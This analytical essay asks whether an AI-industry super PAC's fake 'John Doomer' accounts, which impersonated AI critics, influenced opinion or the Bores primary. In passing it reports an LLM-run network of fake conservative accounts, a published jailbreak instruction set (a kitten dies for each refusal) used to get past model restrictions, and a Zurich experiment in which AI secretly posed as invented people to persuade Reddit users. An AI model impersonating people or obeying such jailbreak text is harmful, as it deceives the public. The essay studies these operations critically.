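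Some strangers did see the posts, since Johnston says that people who commented took them seriously. The rifle post also responded to somebody's warning about AI. If the vendor posted it as a reply, anyone reading that warning could have seen it, even if "John Doomer" had no followers. But most people who read warnings about AI on X are involved in the debate too.

Build American AI's ordinary recruitment ads had drawn between 10 million and 12 million views by the beginning of March, according to Transformer. They cost $500,000 to $600,000, or about five cents a view. At that rate, a meme seen by 10,000 people would have been worth about $500 of advertising. A joke may hold people's attention better than an ad, and memes tend to get more engagement than other political images, but the accounts would have needed some very popular posts to have much influence compared with the ads.

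By contrast, Coxon's message about resigning from Anthropic was genuinely popular on X, with more than 100 million views in a day, Obsolete reports. The newsletter adds that no astroturf campaign could draw that many views, because if one could, "the AI industry would have a much better image."

The rifle post almost certainly reached more people after 3 June than before, because newsletters described it and Politico was still discussing the account in July. But those readers learned about the post and its sponsor together, so they saw it as an embarrassment that an industry group had paid for, the opposite of what the vendor wanted.

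There is no public example of anyone citing "John Doomer" as a real critic. People associated with the super PAC did blame inflammatory language for the attack on Altman's property, but they had real people to quote. Acutus, for instance, used John Sherman's podcast remarks about data centres. A recording of a named campaigner is much more useful for that purpose than posts from an anonymous account, which a careful reporter wouldn't quote. Somebody may have shared a screenshot in a group chat as proof of what AI's critics are like, which would leave no public trace. That may be how such an account has most of its influence.

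### What happened when someone measured a fake network

The most useful comparison is a network of fake accounts that tried to influence the 2024 American elections on X. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a Clemson University report, identified at least 686 of these accounts, which had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024.

The operators posed as ordinary conservatives and used a language model to reply to real people's posts. The profiles had pictures of Trump, Christian symbols and traditional families, and one biography read "Girl Mom :)". Many replies were about football or hockey, probably to make the accounts look normal. The political replies supported Trump, attacked Democratic senators and took sides in two Republican primaries.

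Some of the accounts' replies revealed that an AI model was writing them. In May 2024 one account told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". The operators switched to a less restricted model the next month, and some replies then mentioned saving kittens. Linvill and Warren traced these mentions to a published set of instructions, which includes a warning that a kitten will die each time the model refuses a request.

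Hardly anyone responded to the network. The accounts had an average of 23.8 followers, most of whom also seemed to be fake. By mid-September, their posts had received a total of 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts, or about one like for every 42 posts and one repost for every 53.

The network got very few likes and reposts, but its view counts suggest it still had a sizeable audience. A typical post got several dozen views, because replies appear under other people's posts, where those people's followers can see them. If the average was 40, the network got over five million views in total, about half as many as Build American AI's recruitment ads. This is a rough estimate, since the average may differ from the typical count, and many of the views came from people scrolling past.

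Linvill and Warren compare the replies to yard signs, which make a candidate look popular without making an argument. They judged that no single account had a substantial impact. They didn't survey people who saw the replies, so they couldn't say whether the network as a whole changed any opinions. The operators made about 4,000 posts on the two Republican primaries in which the network backed candidates, but both candidates, Frank LaRose in Ohio and Blake Masters in Arizona, lost.

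Build American AI's vendor is known to have run only two accounts. With so few, it couldn't build up millions of views a few dozen at a time, as a network of hundreds could, so it needed people to share its posts. Its job was also harder in one respect, because "John Doomer" had to be memorable enough to give a whole movement a bad name, while a fake Trump supporter only has to add to a crowd.

### Impersonation with an advertising budget

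A conservative nonprofit called Building America's Future tried a more expensive version of the same trick in 2024. Its campaign, Progress 2028, posed as a left-wing plan for a Kamala Harris presidency and ran ads praising her for positions likely to alarm moderate voters, such as compulsory gun buybacks. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, found that the nonprofit had registered "Progress 2028" as an alias.

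Like "John Doomer", Progress 2028 pretended to speak for the side it opposed. But its sponsor paid to run ads and could choose who saw them, while "John Doomer" depended on people finding the account. The ads were also more believable. A voter could easily think that a group of Harris supporters wanted stricter gun laws, whereas sending dryer lint to technology companies sounds like a joke.

Advertising leaves records, including a registered name and entries in the platforms' public ad archives. Unpaid posts leave far fewer, which suits a sponsor who values secrecy more than reach. Even for Progress 2028, nobody has shown how many votes the ads changed. Trump's victory doesn't establish their effect, because the ad campaign was a tiny part of what voters saw that autumn.

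### Can an invented person change minds?

The best evidence on covert accounts suggests that they usually don't influence people. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Russia's campaign of fake American accounts on Twitter during the 2016 election. They surveyed about 1,500 Americans more than once and combined the answers with data on what appeared in respondents' feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and later changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

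Part of the explanation is who saw the posts. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the people who saw the most posts were strong Republicans, whose views could not shift much further. If "Doomers are dumb" mainly reached people who already found AI's critics annoying, it also had little room to change opinions. The study couldn't rule out very small effects, or effects on people who weren't in the survey.

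In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people share an opinion and invite others to change it. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's moderators complained that nobody had consented to the experiment, and the researchers decided not to publish the results.

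The Zurich comments had big advantages, though. Their readers had asked someone to argue with them, and each comment was a full argument written for one person. An invented identity can make a good argument more persuasive, but the rifle post contained no argument.

"John Doomer" also wasn't trying to win people over to his own opinions. If the vendor wanted to persuade anyone, it was by making AI's critics look dangerous or stupid. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, describes two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Surprisingly, people who read about a radical group using tactics such as violence or property destruction became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison.

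So a fake extremist could help the people he was supposed to discredit. Someone who had just seen the rifle post might find a legislator's AI safety bill moderate by comparison. But this effect depends on readers distinguishing the extremist from the legislator, and "Doomers are dumb" could have helped the network by encouraging people to put everyone who worries about AI in the same category. Nobody has tested the two kinds of post together.

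A fake account with few followers can also matter if it influences someone who has many. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation linked to China that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The real audience was the influencer's followers, who didn't need to see the fake accounts. The nearest equivalent for "John Doomer" would be if the account convinced a politician or commentator that AI's critics were turning violent. There is no sign that this happened, but it would be hard to detect from outside.

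### What changed after the exposé?

The accounts' exposure had few visible consequences for the network. Transformer's weekly briefing on 5 June gave the story two sentences. Its main news was a 269-page draft of a federal AI bill that two members of Congress had released the day before, as Build American AI's admission was becoming public.

The strongest reaction came from campaigners who already opposed the super PAC. Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project used the story to argue that the PAC was doing OpenAI's bidding. The group also said the industry's money was becoming a liability for candidates who took it, but it gave no evidence that voters had heard of the meme accounts or cared about them.

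No candidate is publicly known to have rejected the network's support because of the accounts. Super PACs don't give money to campaigns, so candidates had nothing to return. They could only have disowned the help, which would have drawn attention to a story most voters had never heard. Some may also have feared annoying a group that had just spent millions attacking Alex Bores.

The leadership didn't change either. CNBC still called Vlasto a co-leader of Leading the Future in a later report on what AI companies wanted from their election spending. The network also doesn't seem to have announced that it dropped the meme vendor.

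The biggest loss that might be connected to the exposé is the Brockmans' second $25 million donation, though it was already overdue. OpenAI's statement distancing itself from the super PAC came out two days before the exposé, so it can't have been a response to it.

Politico's July profile of Vlasto and Moffatt suggests the accounts kept hurting the network after they were exposed. A month later, the two strategists wanted to talk about winning elections but still had to answer for "John Doomer" in a national publication. Reporters now have good reason to ask the network about any anonymous account that helps it.

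The accounts may also harm real critics of AI, because people who know that an industry group invented one alarming critic can more easily suspect that the next one is fake. Obsolete reports that Coxon's message in September prompted conspiracy theories, although Coxon was a real researcher who had actually resigned. Those theories might well have appeared without "John Doomer", since people on X routinely suspect one another of being paid.

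### The Bores race

Bores lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan on 23 June, 20 days after the exposé. Leading the Future had spent about $8.2 million against him, but nothing about the result shows that the meme accounts helped defeat him.

It isn't clear that even the super PAC's advertising turned voters against Bores. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argued the day before the vote that the crypto industry's methods hadn't worked for AI, and reported that Bores had gained support after the super PAC began attacking him. His defeat doesn't refute this. The attacks could have made a little-known state legislator famous, and more voters could still have preferred someone else. The attacks could also have helped him at first but ultimately made him lose. Finding out which happened would require good polling from before and after the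 ads, and would be complicated by the nearly $10 million that a safety group put into a super PAC supporting him.

The accounts could have changed few votes, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a million different Americans saw their posts, which is generous, and were spread evenly across the country's 435 congressional districts. About 2,300 of them would live in Bores's district, where only registered Democrats could vote in the primary. If all 2,300 were registered Democrats and one in a hundred changed their vote, that would be 23 votes. People in Manhattan may be more likely than most to follow arguments about AI on X, but even ten times as many votes would decide only a very close race.

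The exposé could also have helped Bores. Voters who heard that an industry group had posed as a violent AI critic might have felt some sympathy for the industry's main target. So it isn't possible to say whether the accounts lost him votes or won him some. Lawmakers in Albany were still willing to back his legislation. In the week of the exposé, both houses of the New York legislature unanimously passed a bill he had sponsored to protect children from harmful chatbots, according to The Tech Oversight Project.

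### The midterms

The November elections are even less useful as a test. Transformer judged afterwards that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety rules had done well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If that is right, two anonymous accounts about AI can't have changed many votes.

Leading the Future also spent little on contested races in the general election, so its candidates' results are weak evidence of its power. Veronica Irwin, a reporter at Transformer, had written that in the year's first primaries the super PAC was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own" while its rival Public First put money where it might tip the result. In Oklahoma, both groups planned to spend money to support the same Republican, Kevin Hern. A win for him would have improved both their records without showing that either had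 helped him.

The accounts can't be blamed for the industry's bad year either, because Americans had turned against parts of the AI boom for reasons unrelated to memes. In the week of the exposé, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres in their city. Transformer reported the same week that only 26% of Americans supported building data centres for AI, the lowest share in 15 large economies. The vendor may have been trying to make opposition to AI look ridiculous, but that opposition was growing. It might have grown slightly faster or slower without the accounts, but no one can observe what would have happened.

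### What would count as evidence?

The accounts' view counts would help show whether they influenced anyone. X shows account holders how many times people have seen each post, and a vendor would normally pass these numbers on to its client. Dated figures would separate the views before 3 June from those the exposé caused. If the posts had only a few thousand views before that date, they could not have influenced many people by then.

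If the numbers turned out to be large, an experiment could test how the posts affect people. Researchers could show one group the rifle post, a second group the same post with a label naming Build American AI as its sponsor, and a third group an unrelated post, then ask all three whether they support safety rules for AI companies. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the false identity mattered, which is also the main point in dispute about whether the account was satire.

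Such an experiment would have to be large because one post probably has a tiny effect. If about half of people already support safety rules, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. Even then, they would be measuring opinions just after people saw the post, weeks before a vote.

Linking the accounts to an election result would require even more evidence. Researchers would need to know which voters in the district saw the posts and what those voters thought beforehand, then compare them with similar voters who hadn't seen the posts. Eady and colleagues could do something like this for 2016 because their survey was already under way when the Russian accounts were active. For the Bores race, it is too late to ask voters what they thought before they saw "John Doomer".
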